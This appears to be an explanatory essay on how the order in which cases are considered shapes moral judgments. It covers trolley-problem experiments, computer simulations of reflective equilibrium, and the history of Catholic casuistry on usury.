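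Trapdoor is probably the closest guide to Loop because it also divided people who saw it alone, 40% of whom disapproved. Seeing three cases that people find more acceptable first did not raise Trapdoor's rating (3.24, against 3.40 alone), while seeing Push first lowered it to 2.12. If Loop behaves the same way, philosophers who saw Switch first judged Loop roughly as they would have without it, and the gap in the Loop experiment came mainly from Push. That would support Otsuka's imagined history but not his explanation of the real one. But the groups were small, and Loop may not behave like Trapdoor.

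### Why condemnation might carry over

People may want to treat similar cases alike, and *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* includes a motive of this kind in its explanation of the order effect. This motive alone doesn't explain why judgments shift in only one direction. Someone who has just permitted Switch could be consistent by permitting Push, but few people do. The explanation needs a further assumption, for example that the reaction to Push is too strong to change, so people can adjust only their judgment of the milder case.

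A result in Wiegmann and Okan's *Order Effects in Moral Judgment* (2012) makes this account less plausible. Ratings of Switch fell as much among participants who had first read Push without judging it as among those who had judged both. The first group had given no earlier answer to match, although they may have silently formed an opinion.

Push may instead make people think of a principle. Prohibitions usually seem to need a justification and permissions often do not, so someone who condemns Push might think "you must not kill an innocent person" and apply that to later cases. Wiegmann and Okan tried to produce the same effect in the other direction. They required students who started with Switch to justify their verdict, and in another experiment they preceded Switch with an easy case in which a worker has time to save either one person or three. Neither changed the later ratings. This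 may mean that principles don't carry over, or only that "save the greater number" is weaker than "do not kill".

On a third account, emotion carries over. Dilemmas like Push activate brain areas associated with emotion more than Switch does, and that emotion might linger and affect the next judgment. This would also explain the asymmetry, since Switch arouses less emotion. But in an experiment by Wiegmann and Okan, ratings of Switch did not change when people first read an upsetting story about incest or about a couple who neglected their baby. Reading Push first lowered those ratings from 4.02 to 3.28.

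A further experiment varied how many people the push would save. Switch averaged 4.26 after a push that saved nobody, close to the 4.40 it received alone, but its ratings fell clearly after a push that saved three people. Pushing a man to his death for no benefit is presumably no less upsetting than doing it to save three people, so emotion alone seems a poor explanation. A simple rule against killing explains the result no better, because the pointless push breaks that rule most plainly. The effect seems specific to sacrificing one life for others. Ratings of Switch also fell after a case in which a surgeon kills a healthy person to save three patients, though less than they did after Push.

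The causal model theory, which Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann proposed in 2014, explains this by the structure of the actions. As Mihailov and colleagues describe the theory, Push has a single chain that runs from the agent's action through the man's death to the rescue. In Switch, one path leads from the action to the rescue and a separate path leads to the death. Seeing Push first draws attention to the path from action to death. Switch also contains such a path, so the death becomes more salient there and people judge the action more harshly. Seeing Switch first draws attention to a path from action to rescue that avoids the death. Push has no such path, so seeing Switch first doesn't affect how people judge it.

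Wiegmann and Waldmann tested this with a case in which the agent pushes five people off the track to safety, and the train then kills someone further along. Its structure differs from Push's, so their theory predicts no order effect between the two cases. They argue that the emotional account does predict one, because both cases involve pushing. They found no order effect. Mihailov and colleagues consider this single example inconclusive, but they take the order effect in their own trapdoor experiment as evidence that emotion is not the full explanation. Their finding that order affected both teacup verdicts fits the causal theory less well, because approval carried over even though the causal structure had not changed. They have no explanation for this, but suggest that causal paths may matter less when no person is at stake.

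Neither these experiments nor the ones on emotion included Loop, and the causal account does little to predict how Switch would affect it. Loop has the causal structure of Push, because the five are saved by the man's body stopping the trolley, but it looks like Switch. Someone who has just seen Switch may notice only that the trolley turns away from the five. Otsuka points out that diverting the trolley in Loop lessens the threat only because the man stops it. A person who missed this might approve of Loop because Switch came first, even though approval of Switch does not carry over to Push or Trapdoor. Comparing judgments of Loop after Switch with judgments of Loop alone, in the same population, would help show whether Switch has this effect.

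### Could a different first case have changed the debate?

Otsuka's conjecture concerns opinions that lasted for decades, while the experiments measured answers given minutes apart. Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked informally at published papers and found no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's view, but this is weak evidence about whether order has lasting effects. A philosopher may not present the cases in the order she first encountered them. And if nearly all philosophers encountered Switch before any looping case, as Otsuka supposes, the literature can't show how their views would differ if they had encountered the cases in another order.

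Unlike the participants in the experiments, philosophers could also reconsider their first verdicts, and Thomson did. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* reports that she came to think she had been wrong to reject the solution of Philippa Foot, who originated the problem. Foot relied on the idea that killing one person is worse than letting five die. By Thomson's earlier reasoning, that idea implies that a bystander may not turn the trolley even in Switch, so accepting it meant giving up the verdict on which she had based her argument about Loop. So Thomson, who introduced Loop, changed her view even though she had considered Switch first. Seeing Switch first may still have influenced others, who could find the original verdict persuasive for good reasons or merely because it was familiar.

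Replying to Otsuka's comment, Schwitzgebel asked how anyone might test the conjecture. One way, suggested by Otsuka's lecture course, would be to teach some students Push and Loop-Bridge first and others Switch and Loop first, make sure both groups eventually study all the cases and arguments, and ask them about Loop a few years later.

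## A simulated search for reflective equilibrium, one case at a time

Otsuka's conjecture is hard to test on people, because such opinions take years to form and a person can encounter a case for the first time only once. A computer simulation can restart the same reasoner as often as necessary and change only the order of the cases. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulate simple agents that adjust a principle to a series of cases. Each agent is a short program, so the simulation can show where a procedure leads, but not whether people follow it.

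### The method and its gaps

The procedure is a version of reflective equilibrium, a term for both the method and the state of agreement it aims at. Nelson Goodman described the idea in the 1950s as a way to justify rules of inference. If a rule conflicts with inferences that people accept, they can change the rule or give up the inferences, and they continue until their rules and inferences agree.

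John Rawls named the method of reflective equilibrium and applied it to justice. He started from considered judgments, which a person makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not upset and has nothing to gain from the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treated even firm convictions as "provisional fixed points". In the narrow version of the method, a person mostly removes inconsistencies from her initial judgments. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, she also weighs rival principles, the arguments for them and background theories from fields such as psychology, and she may change any of her judgments.

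These descriptions leave out most of the steps. Goodman's, for instance, leaves open whether the person has all the cases from the start or meets them one at a time. Baumgaertner and Lassiter model the second possibility, which they think is closer to how philosophers work, since someone can always invent another thought experiment.

In one example, a person believes that average well-being should be as high as possible. The principle fits her views on vaccination and charity. Then someone argues that eugenics could maximize well-being, and she finds the conclusion intuitively wrong. She can ignore the intuition, set the case aside for later, change the principle, or change how similar a case must be to the examples behind the principle for the principle to apply. All four are compatible with the method as Goodman and Rawls described it.

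### How the model works

A case in the model is a string of yes/no answers about its features, such as YYYN. The distance between two cases is the share of features on which they differ, so YYYN and YYNY, which differ on two of four features, are 0.5 apart. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, and it covers every case whose distance from the centre is no greater than the tolerance. The rule with centre YYYY and tolerance 0.25 therefore covers YYYY and the four cases that differ from it on one feature.

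Some cases carry a label that stands for an intuition, either "accept" or "reject". The rest have no label. An agent starts with a rule and an unsorted pile of cases, and repeats the following steps:

1. Take a case from the pile.
2. If it has no label, accept it if the rule covers it and reject it otherwise.
3. If it has a label that agrees with the rule, give it that verdict.
4. If the label and the rule conflict, deliberate.

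When the agent deliberates, it chooses one of the four responses. It can move the central case, changing as few features as possible, or adjust the tolerance just enough to fit the intuition. It can also delete the label and follow the rule, or postpone the case. When it returns to a postponed case, it ignores the intuition and applies its current rule.

Earlier verdicts are permanent. An agent can change its rule only in ways that leave every accepted case inside the rule and every rejected case outside. If no such change would fit the new intuition, the agent postpones the case and deletes its label. The agent is in equilibrium once it has judged every case and its rule covers exactly the cases it has accepted. It always reaches equilibrium because it considers each case at most twice.

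### Two intuitions that one rule cannot satisfy

This example is the report's own and uses Baumgaertner and Lassiter's procedure. In each case, a doctor withholds a diagnosis. Each case is coded as four letters, Y or N, for whether the patient asked not to be told, whether the news would harm him, whether his family agrees and whether the delay is short. An agent starts with a rule whose central case is YYYY and whose tolerance is 0.25, and resolves conflicts only by moving the central case. Two cases are labelled "accept". In YYNN, the patient asked not to be told and the news would harm him, but his family objects and the delay is long. In NNYY, the family agrees and the delay is short, but the patient wants to know and the news would not harm him.

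Suppose YYNN comes first. It differs from YYYY on two features, so the rule does not cover it. Changing one letter of the centre, to give YYNY or YYYN, would bring YYNN within one feature. The agent makes one of these changes and accepts YYNN. When NNYY arrives, the agent needs a centre within one feature of both cases, but none exists because the two cases differ on all four features. The agent postpones NNYY, deletes its label and eventually rejects it. If NNYY comes first, the agent accepts it and rejects YYNN by the same reasoning.

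The table shows the four possible results, assuming that the other 14 cases come later and have no labels.

| First case | New central case | Cases accepted in the end |
|---|---|---|
| YYNN | YYNY | YYYY, YYNN, YYNY, NYNY, YNNY |
| YYNN | YYYN | YYYY, YYNN, YYYN, NYYN, YNYN |
| NNYY | NYYY | YYYY, NNYY, NYYY, NYNY, NYYN |
| NNYY | YNYY | YYYY, NNYY, YNYY, YNNY, YNYN |

Whichever case comes first determines the outcome, as with cases 4 and 6 on the line, but here the second case gets the opposite verdict instead of the same one. The choice between two equally small moves matters as much as the order. Any two rows have only two accepted cases in common, so two agents that both saw YYNN first can disagree about six of the 16 cases, as many as two agents that saw the cases in different orders. Agents that saw the same order do, however, agree on YYNN and NNYY.

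A case that causes no difficulty can also decide the result. Suppose the agent first considers NYYY, about which it has no intuition. The starting rule covers NYYY, so the agent accepts it. But NYYY and YYNN differ on three features, and no centre is within one feature of both. The agent will now reject YYNN and accept NNYY, whichever comes next.

Order has no such effect on agents with other habits. An agent that only adjusts its tolerance raises it to 0.5 and accepts both YYNN and NNYY in either order, but its rule becomes much looser and covers 11 of the 16 cases, including pairs that have no feature in common. An agent that always deletes the label rejects both YYNN and NNYY, and so does one that always postpones. List's result explains why order affects the first agent. That agent cannot keep both of its intuitions without loosening its rule, which it refuses to do, so the order determines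 which intuition it loses.

### Ten agents

In the simulations, cases have five features, so there are 32 possible cases and 128 possible rules, excluding trivial rules that cover every case or none. If every rule were equally likely, two agents would end with the same rule less than 1% of the time. Each run has ten agents that do not communicate. Baumgaertner and Lassiter counted the different equilibria these agents reached. The count ranges from one, when all ten agree, to ten, when all differ.

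Most agents have a preferred response to conflicts. For example, an agent might move the central case 94% of the time and use each of the other three responses 2% of the time. Some agents choose among the four responses at random.

When the agents had little in common, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. The starting rule mattered most. Averaged over the other settings, agents that began with different rules agreed less in their best case than agents that began with the same rule did in their worst. But a shared rule was far from enough. The groups that came closest to agreement also shared their preferred responses, their ranking of which features matter most, the proportion of labelled cases and the order of cases. With all of this in common, agents that mostly moved the centre or mostly adjusted the tolerance often ended up with one rule or a few. Baumgaertner and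 Lassiter think real people are very unlikely ever to have so much in common.

Agents with more intuitions disagreed more, even though intuitions are the evidence they are trying to fit. An agent deliberates only when an intuition conflicts with its rule, so more intuitions mean more occasions to choose. Two agents that choose differently have different rules from then on, and those rules conflict with different intuitions later. Agents that adjusted their tolerance agreed more than those that moved the centre, because only four non-trivial rules are available if the centre never moves. But an agent that adjusts its tolerance can tighten its rule until it covers nothing, not even its own central case, if it begins with a low tolerance and meets a run of cases labelled "reject".

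Perhaps the intuitions disagreed too much with one another, since in most runs they were assigned at random. Baumgaertner and Lassiter therefore tried a pattern in which only cases ending in Y could be labelled "accept" and only cases ending in N could be labelled "reject". This brought agents closer together when about 2% of cases had labels, but made no discernible difference when more than 10% did.

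Agents that considered the cases in the same sequence still split, because their responses to conflicts were slightly random. Different sequences split them further. All the agents eventually judged the same 32 cases, so Page's rival explanation, that people disagree because they have met different cases, does not apply.

In a finer comparison, two rules counted as largely overlapping if they had the same tolerance and their centres differed on at most two of the five features. Runs with the same starting rule produced largely overlapping rules more often than runs with the same order, and runs that shared both did so most often. Even those runs usually ended with rules that did not largely overlap. Most of the disagreements were therefore not small, and order was one of several causes.

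### How much depends on the ban

The model's least realistic assumption is that verdicts are permanent. Rawls treated convictions as fixed points only provisionally, and Thomson gave up her verdict on Switch after more than twenty years. Baumgaertner and Lassiter defend the ban on revising verdicts as a simplification that favours the method, because agents who could re-judge cases might keep changing their verdicts and never reach equilibrium. They argue that we should not expect real people, who face further complications, to do better than the idealized agents.

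That argument works for whether each agent reaches an equilibrium. It is weaker for whether agents reach the same one, because a ban on revising verdicts also makes early accidents permanent. The ban helps each agent settle but may well make agreement between agents less likely, so the simulations are not a best case for agreement. Baumgaertner and Lassiter recognize this kind of trade-off, in which a procedure can guarantee that each agent settles somewhere but make it less likely that they all settle in the same place. They do not object to adding a way to re-judge cases.

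The doctor example suggests that re-judging would remove only some conflicts. If an agent could reopen its verdict on NYYY, a case on which it never had an intuition, that verdict would no longer force it to reject YYNN. The original conflict between YYNN and NNYY would remain even if the agent withdrew both verdicts, because no rule with a tolerance of 0.25 covers both cases. On the line, by contrast, judging cases 4 and 6 together gave a single answer.

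### When all the cases are available at once

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, modelled the other reading of Goodman. Their agent has a fixed list of sentences on a topic and knows from the start which sentences follow from which. It holds a set of commitments C, which are sentences it accepts, and a theory T, which is a set of principles from the same list. A formula scores each combination:

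Z = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness

Account measures how well the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity is higher when few principles imply many sentences. Faithfulness falls as the agent abandons commitments it started with. The weights on these three measures add up to one. The agent chooses the theory that scores best given its current commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. It can drop any commitment at any stage, including its initial ones.

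In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) illustrates this with a trolley example based on Thomson's later work. The agent begins with three commitments: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert the trolley in Switch, and nobody may push the man in Push. The agent can also adopt a principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing one. This principle implies the first and third commitments and contradicts the second. With Freivogel's weights, the agent adopts the principle and reverses its verdict on Switch, as Thomson did.

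The order of the cases cannot affect this agent. It compares whole sets of commitments at each step, so, as Freivogel points out, there is no series of single adjustments whose order could matter. Path dependence can still arise when two options tie in score and the agent must pick one at random.

One example in Beisbart and colleagues is designed to produce such a tie. The agent starts out accepting five sentences, numbered 3 to 7. Sentence 1 would make a good principle because it implies 3, 4 and 5, but it also implies that 6 is false. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7, but also that 4 is false. The two principles are equally good but incompatible, so a random choice determines whether the agent ends up accepting 1 and denying 6 or accepting 2 and denying 4.

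Freivogel measured how common such forks are by running the model on 13,000 randomly generated topics, with two sets of starting commitments for each. Each topic had seven sentences and their negations. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to an equilibrium that had the highest possible score and a theory that matched the commitments exactly. Of those starting points, 77% led to only one such equilibrium, and 23% led to at least two from the same starting commitments, arguments and weights.

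So making all the cases available removes the effect of their order without guaranteeing a single end point. The 23% is not directly comparable with the results for ten agents, because the two models represent principles differently and set different requirements for them. Baumgaertner and Lassiter advise against comparing the models' performance. It is also doubtful how far the second model applies to novel cases, because a person who doesn't yet know what cases she will face cannot weigh them all together, and she may have to act on her verdict about one before the next appears.

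### When agents hear each other's verdicts

The ten agents worked alone, but people usually know how others have judged a case. A 2024 extension of the one-case-at-a-time model lets seven agents announce their verdicts to their neighbours in a network. Neighbours that have already judged the case ignore the announcement. The others use it mainly to break ties. If a neighbour's intuition and rule conflict, it tries to change whichever disagrees with the announced verdict. If it has no intuition, a verdict that contradicts its rule can prompt it to change the rule. An announcement never decides the case for a neighbour or gives it a new intuition, so it is much weaker than binding legal precedent. Neighbours still cannot revise their earlier verdicts.

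These simulations have a correct rule, with centre 11111 (1 for yes, 0 for no) and a tolerance of one feature. The agents start from random centres. In one condition, the available intuitions are the minimum needed to identify the rule: accept 11110, accept 11101 and reject 11100. Only 11111 and 11100 are within one feature of both accepted cases, and the third intuition rules out 11100 as the centre. In the other condition, the available intuitions cover all 32 cases, each labelled correctly. The number of copies of these intuitions spread among the agents varies from one to seven.

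The largest group of agreeing agents generally found the correct rule more often when agents had more connections and so heard more verdicts, especially when every agent had the three key intuitions. But agreement remained limited. With only the three intuitions in circulation, the largest group that found the correct rule had fewer than two members on average. Announcements spread information, but they also give agents more chances to change their rules, which they can do in different ways.

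When every agent had all 32 correct intuitions, the largest group always found the correct rule, with or without a network. So more intuitions need not cause disagreement. They did among the ten agents because their labels often fitted no single rule, which agrees with List's result. The condition with three intuitions resembles his weaker form of order dependence. The intuitions are consistent and determine the correct rule, but an agent may judge unlabelled cases by its mistaken starting rule before it reaches the labelled ones, and it cannot revise those verdicts.

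Better-connected agents are more likely to settle on a single rule, possibly whether or not it is correct. Which rule they settle on depends on accidents of the group's history. An agent that happens to judge a case early influences everyone who has not yet judged it, so a different sequence of turns could have led the group to a different rule. Precedent reduces disagreement within a group partly because the same accidents influence all its members. However, the simulations do not show how much of this is due to order alone, because the starting centres and the distribution of intuitions also varied at random between runs.

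### Do several end points undermine the method?

Many philosophers regard reflective equilibrium as the main way to justify moral principles, so some critics see the possibility of several end points as a serious defect. Their argument can be put together from several versions as follows:

1. A person can apply the method without error and still reach any of several conflicting end points.
2. Which one she reaches can depend on something that has no bearing on which is correct, such as the order of the cases.
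3. If such a factor could have led her to a conflicting conclusion by an equally faultless use of the method, the method does not justify the conclusion she reached.
4. Therefore, a principle is not justified merely because she holds it in reflective equilibrium.

The simulations make it hard to deny that several end points are possible. Freivogel credits the philosophers Daniel Bonevac and Tristram McPherson with arguing for this before the models existed. Bonevac, writing in 2004, drew on belief revision theory, the formal study of how to change a set of beliefs. Between them, they pointed out that the order in which a person makes adjustments matters and that the method often permits more than one adjustment.

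A defender could reply that all these models are narrow, whereas Rawls's ideal requires a person to consider every plausible principle and all the arguments for each. But nobody can do that, and it is unclear whether it would help, since ties remain in Beisbart and colleagues' model even though the agent considers the whole topic.

In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a different objection to the method. They granted, for the sake of argument, that each person has only one end point, but argued that people who start from different judgments may reach different end points. They considered whether it would help to start only from judgments that a person is justified in holding. Baumgaertner and Lassiter interpret this as requiring all agents to begin with the same rule, intuitions and order of cases, and they found that such agents could still diverge.

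That only partly tests the proposal, because the intuitions people share may still conflict with one another. If people's justified judgments all fitted a single principle and covered enough cases, people might converge as the agents with 32 correct labels did. But critics of the method doubt that anyone starts with such a set of judgments.

The claim that order is irrelevant is true by design in the simulations, because the sequence carries no information about the cases. Horne and Livengood argued that for people it sometimes does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another reply, that wide reflective equilibrium includes psychological findings about order effects, so a person who knows about them can compensate. This is optimistic if compensating means thinking harder, since instructions to reflect did not reduce the effect in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment. Going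 through the cases again in a different order would be more useful. An agent that did this and reached both YYNN and NNYY would discover that it had strong reasons to accept each, and that only the order had determined which one it accepted.

Most defenders resist the third premise. T. M. Scanlon suggests that someone who finds no fault in the steps that led to either of two equilibria can conclude that both views are equally justified. He considers this pluralism rather than the view that justification is relative to each person. Freivogel takes a similar position and uses his simulations to answer the charge that such pluralism would let people justify anything. For each of 30 topics, he started the agent from all 2,186 possible sets of commitments, and the typical topic had only 22 different end points. The method also brought agents somewhat closer together. Of the pairs he compared,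 7% had compatible commitments at the start and 31% did at the end.

These figures are less reassuring for someone who cares about one particular question. On all 30 topics, every sentence belonged to at least one end point and its negation to another, because the starting commitments were so diverse. From any single set of starting commitments, this almost never happened for the whole list of sentences (8 times in 30,879), but for someone deciding whether to turn the trolley, it matters if even that one sentence varies. Order also plays no part in Freivogel's model, so his results cannot show how many end points a person could reach by meeting the same cases in different sequences.

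The argument also doesn't establish its full conclusion. In Beisbart and colleagues' model, no step lowers the agent's score, so an agent at either of two tied end points scores at least as high as when it began, and usually higher. It may have removed contradictions and found a principle that explains most of what it believes. That seems to give it some justification for holding its view over the one it started with. But the improvement gives it no reason to prefer its view to the other end point, and it would need such a reason to tell someone who had reached that end point that he was wrong.

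Rawls's further reply was to lower the method's ambitions. He described the search for equilibrium as "a kind of psychology" that studies people's moral conceptions without assuming that there are objective moral truths. If the aim is to describe what a person thinks, having several end points may not look like a failure. McPherson, in *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that path dependence undermines this project too, because if what a person would believe in wide reflective equilibrium depends on the route she takes, the psychologist has nothing determinate to describe. McPherson also doubts that psychology would answer the questions that make people want a method in ethics, such as whether moral inquiry can succeed despite persistent disagreement. A defender could instead describe the whole range of a person's possible end points, but that range would not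 be a single moral conception that she could use to decide cases.

Folke Tersman, a defender of reflective equilibrium, called the lack of convergence the "most troubling" objection to it. He and Scanlon both stress that an equilibrium is provisional. A person who learns that someone equally careful has reached a different one has a reason to reexamine her own, and may revise it. This helps people who talk to each other, but it helps less when the alternative conclusions exist only in sequences a person never followed, particularly if she resembles the agent that rejects NNYY. By the time that agent reaches equilibrium, it has deleted the label that recorded its intuition in favour of NNYY, and its rule fits its remaining intuitions perfectly.

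## Usury: how casuists extended a prohibition through successive exceptions

The simulated agents could adjust their rule but never withdraw a verdict. Catholic theologians who wrote about usury faced a similar restriction. Usury then meant any profit on a loan, and a decree of 1314 ordered the Church to punish as a heretic anyone who stubbornly denied that it was a sin, so nobody could safely question the prohibition itself. Yet by the eighteenth century a Catholic could lend money at interest in most commercial circumstances, largely because theologians had approved new contracts by comparing them with ones they already allowed.

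### Reasoning from one case to the next

This way of working is called casuistry. *The Abuse of Casuistry* (Jonsen and Toulmin, 1988) defends it as a method of moral reasoning and uses usury as one of three main examples. *The Return of Casuistry* (Keenan, 1996) explains their account. A casuist begins with paradigms, cases whose answers are already clear, and sorts other cases by how closely their circumstances resemble a paradigm's. Jonsen and Toulmin call this sorting a taxonomy. The casuist judges a new case by comparing it with the paradigms, rather than by deducing a verdict from a principle. General statements such as "candidates ought to be physically suitable" serve only as rules of thumb.

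That maxim belongs to Keenan's own example, in which a man with HIV applies to join a religious order. If the committee compares his case with the medical examination the order already requires, his infection counts against him, because the order needs people who are fit to work. But if it thinks of a poor school district that screens out teachers with HIV to save money, rejecting him looks like discrimination. Keenan points out that the choice of paradigm steers the discussion, and suggests that this man's case could become a paradigm for later candidates with disabilities. The sequence of cases could therefore matter, since a committee can only compare a new case with cases it has already settled.

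### From the poor neighbour to every borrower

The paradigm case of usury is charging interest on a loan to a neighbour in need. If a man borrows grain because his crop has failed, a lender who demands extra grain in return is profiting from his hunger.

In *Authority, Usury and Contraception*, the legal historian John T. Noonan (1966) describes how the prohibition spread widely before the exceptions multiplied. Two of the biblical passages on usury seem to ask only for charity or moderation, and a third allows usury to foreigners. St Jerome thought that the prophets had extended the ban to loans to anyone. St Ambrose applied it to people who lent to businessmen and took their profit in merchandise. In the twelfth century Gratian, who compiled an influential collection of church law, defined usury as anything the lender demands beyond the principal. Popes then condemned various ways around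 the rule, such as charging a higher price for goods sold on credit.

So by 1450, the date Noonan chooses as the height of the prohibition, the definition of usury covered a merchant's loan to finance a voyage just as much as a loan to a starving man. Someone reasoning from the paradigm case of the starving man could instead see the merchant's loan as a very different case, to which the objection to exploiting hunger hardly applies. The later exceptions relied on that difference but left the definition in place.

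### Loss suffered, gain forgone and risk

The prohibition never covered every payment to a lender. Thomas Aquinas argued, in Matthew Advent's (2024) summary, that charging more than the sum lent violates the equality that justice requires in an exchange. Compensation for a loss restores equality, so a lender can claim it, as can anyone who loses money because of someone else. The Gibbons Institute's *A Thomistic Approach to Usury* gives the modern example of someone who lends the money she had set aside for a discounted conference ticket, later has to pay full price, and so may charge the borrower the difference. According to Noonan, theologians in 1450 accepted compensation for losses that lenders had actually incurred.

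The casuists compared the next ground, gain forgone, with loss. A merchant who takes money out of his business to make a loan gives up the profit it would have earned, and later followers of Aquinas treated that as a special kind of loss. This step looks small but has large consequences, because a lender can document a loss but can only estimate a forgone profit, and in a commercial city almost anyone with spare money could have invested it.

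Theologians took longer to accept a charge for risk to the principal. Every loan carries some risk of default, so every lender could have claimed such a charge, and the theologians of 1450 refused it as a way of evading the prohibition. Noonan's history therefore shows that the three grounds were accepted as exceptions at different times.

Comparisons could also fail to settle a question. Florence had forced its citizens to lend to the city, and some theologians allowed these lenders interest because the loans were compulsory. Other people then bought the lenders' claims at a discount and received the same interest, though nobody had forced them to buy. Tuscan moralists could not agree whether the buyers were more like the original lenders or like usurers. St Antoninus, the archbishop of Florence, thought the trade wrong but would not impose his opinion, and he advised preachers to avoid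 the subject.

### Insurance and the triple contract

Payment for bearing risk gained acceptance through a different contract, marine insurance. In the 1230s Pope Gregory IX condemned a type of sea loan in which the lender accepted the risk of losing his capital, and for centuries readers took this ruling to forbid marine insurance as well. In the early sixteenth century, when European ships were sailing to the Americas and Asia, merchants asked theologians at the University of Paris to reconsider the question. As Keenan recounts, John Mair and others compared the insurer, who guarantees that the value of a cargo will arrive, with a ship's captain, who undertakes to deliver the cargo itself. The captain's work was plainly legitimate, so they concluded that the insurer's was too.

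Once insurance was acceptable, it could be combined with other contracts. *In Defense of Commercial Capitalism* (Decock, 2012) describes the "triple contract", which combined a partnership, an insurance contract and a sale. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an investor puts 100 ducats into a merchant's business and expects a profit of about 12 a year, though he could lose everything. This is a partnership, which theologians had long permitted because the investor shares the risk. He then gives up 4 of the expected 12 in return for a guarantee of his capital, which is insurance. Finally, he sells the remaining uncertain 8 for a guaranteed 5.

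If he makes each contract with a different person, none of them looks like a loan, but if he makes all three with the merchant, he hands over 100 ducats, receives 5 a year and eventually gets his 100 back, just as he would with a loan at 5%.

Supporters of the triple contract could compare each part with a contract that was already lawful, but many jurists, theologians and legislators compared the whole with a loan and opposed it. The Jesuit Leonard Lessius defended it. Keenan calls it the hard case that finally led moralists to accept one form of lending for profit. Judged alone under the rule of 1450, it would surely have counted as usury, because the investor takes a fixed profit and bears none of a partner's risk. An intermediate verdict made a different answer possible, as it did for the second case on the line.

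### What remained of the prohibition

Noonan says that by the seventeenth century the revised rules could accommodate almost every modern credit transaction. When Pope Benedict XIV restated the doctrine in 1745, he maintained that a loan by itself gives the lender no right to a profit, but he accepted that other grounds could provide "entirely just and legitimate reasons" for asking more (quoted in Practical Distributism's *Our Usurious Economy*, 2022). A lender who could point to a likely loss or a forgone gain had such a reason.

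The principle had therefore kept its old wording but lost most of its commercial applications. Noonan mentions Catholic traditionalists, from Peter Ballerini in the eighteenth century to Hilaire Belloc in the twentieth, who believed that the absolute rule still bound the Church.

### Pascal: small steps to a forbidden place

Blaise Pascal made the most famous attack on this reasoning while it was still in use. In *Letter VIII* (1656) of his *Provincial Letters*, Pascal imagines a friendly monk who proudly explains the maxims of Jesuit casuists. One casuist, Father Bauny, supplies a speech, in effect a short version of the triple contract, for anyone asked for a loan. The lender should say that he has no money to lend but does have some to invest for a share of profit and loss. Since the profit may be hard to agree on, he will instead accept a fixed amount and a guarantee of his principal.

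The monk's favourite device is the Mohatra. A man who needs 20 pistoles buys goods for 30, payable within a year, and immediately sells them back to the same merchant for 20 in cash. If he pays at the end of the year, he has borrowed at 50% interest. The casuist Escobar notes that laws forbid this bargain, but holds that it can be lawful if both prices stay within the normal range and the parties have not agreed on the resale beforehand. Pascal's narrator says he had always thought usury meant getting back more money than one lent.

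That remark contains the satire's serious point. Each contract in a long chain may closely resemble the one before it, and the last may still be almost identical to what the prohibition was meant to stop. A casuist can guard against this, as the narrator does, by comparing every new case with the original paradigm as well as with the latest exception.

Casuists could reply that the distinctions were often real. A partner whose ship sinks loses his money, while a lender can still demand repayment. This justifies partnership better than it justifies Bauny's speech, because the guarantee removes the risk that distinguished a partner from a lender. Jonsen and Toulmin, in *The Abuse of Casuistry*, blame the abuse of the method and not the method itself. Vismara (2018), in *Moral Economy and The Jesuits*, adds that Pascal's target was less uniform than he suggested, because many Jesuits were neither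 casuists nor lenient.

The disagreement among casuists also limits how much path dependence we should expect. The Philosophers' Magazine reports that learned authors gave opposite answers, so confessors never acquired a body of settled judgments to consult like case law. Later writers could argue from earlier exceptions but were not obliged to go further.

### Arras: paradigms borrowed from practice

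The bioethicist John Arras raised a different problem in *Getting Down to Cases*, first published in 1991. If paradigms are cases on which a community already agrees, it is hard to see how casuistry could show that the community is wrong. He also questioned how casuists decide which cases are morally significant and what they can do when there is no consensus.

The history of usury gives this objection some support. The Medici bank grew on deposits that paid interest while theologians still classed deposits as loans. The interest was usually payable "at the discretion" of the bank, so depositors had no assured profit, but they hoped for one, and hoping for profit on a loan was already a sin. Keenan says that by the early sixteenth century a ban on underwriting overseas expeditions had become unthinkable. If so, Mair and his colleagues may have known what answer they needed before they thought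 of the captain. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspected philosophers of similarly choosing principles to fit verdicts they had reached for other reasons.

Keenan answers that modern casuists choose their paradigms in public, where anyone can dispute them. He also cites the philosopher John Kekes, who argues that principles too are drawn from a society's prevailing conduct, so someone who reasons from principles has no purer source. Richard Miller, in *Casuistry and Modern Ethics* (1996), acknowledges that casuistry was mocked for permissiveness and ideological blindness. He proposes using concrete cases and broader moral traditions to examine each other.

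These replies suggest that casuistry is no worse than its rivals, but they don't show that it can resist a consensus. When the bankers of Siena protested that no state could survive without usury, St Bernardine replied that the objection was blasphemy, because God would not have commanded the impossible. He managed to resist local practice, but by appealing to a commandment rather than a paradigm case.

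### Would another order have ended elsewhere?

If theologians had been asked about a guaranteed investment with a fixed return before they had accepted insurance, they would probably have condemned it, because the nearest settled cases, the ordinary loan and Gregory's sea loan, were both forbidden. Insurance would then have looked like one component of a condemned contract. The analogy to the captain might still have persuaded them to accept it, but the resemblance to that contract would have been a strong reason not to.

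Gregory's ruling is some evidence that an early verdict could have this kind of influence, since it obstructed insurance for so long. But theologians eventually found ways around it, so the episode shows a long delay, which is a weaker effect than a permanent difference.

Noonan's explanation gives order a much smaller role. He argues that the prohibition existed to protect the poor from exploitation, encourage the rich to share their wealth and direct capital to the good of the community. A ban on all profit from loans served these purposes in a medieval village but not in a commercial economy, so theologians rewrote the rule to preserve its purpose. On this view, they would have accepted commercial credit whichever contract they had considered first. Protestant history offers a little support. *Johann Gerhard and the Good Use of Usury*, an introduction to a Lutheran theologian's work, also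 describes a slowly spreading understanding of the market's needs. But Lutherans inherited the medieval arguments, so their history is not an independent test.

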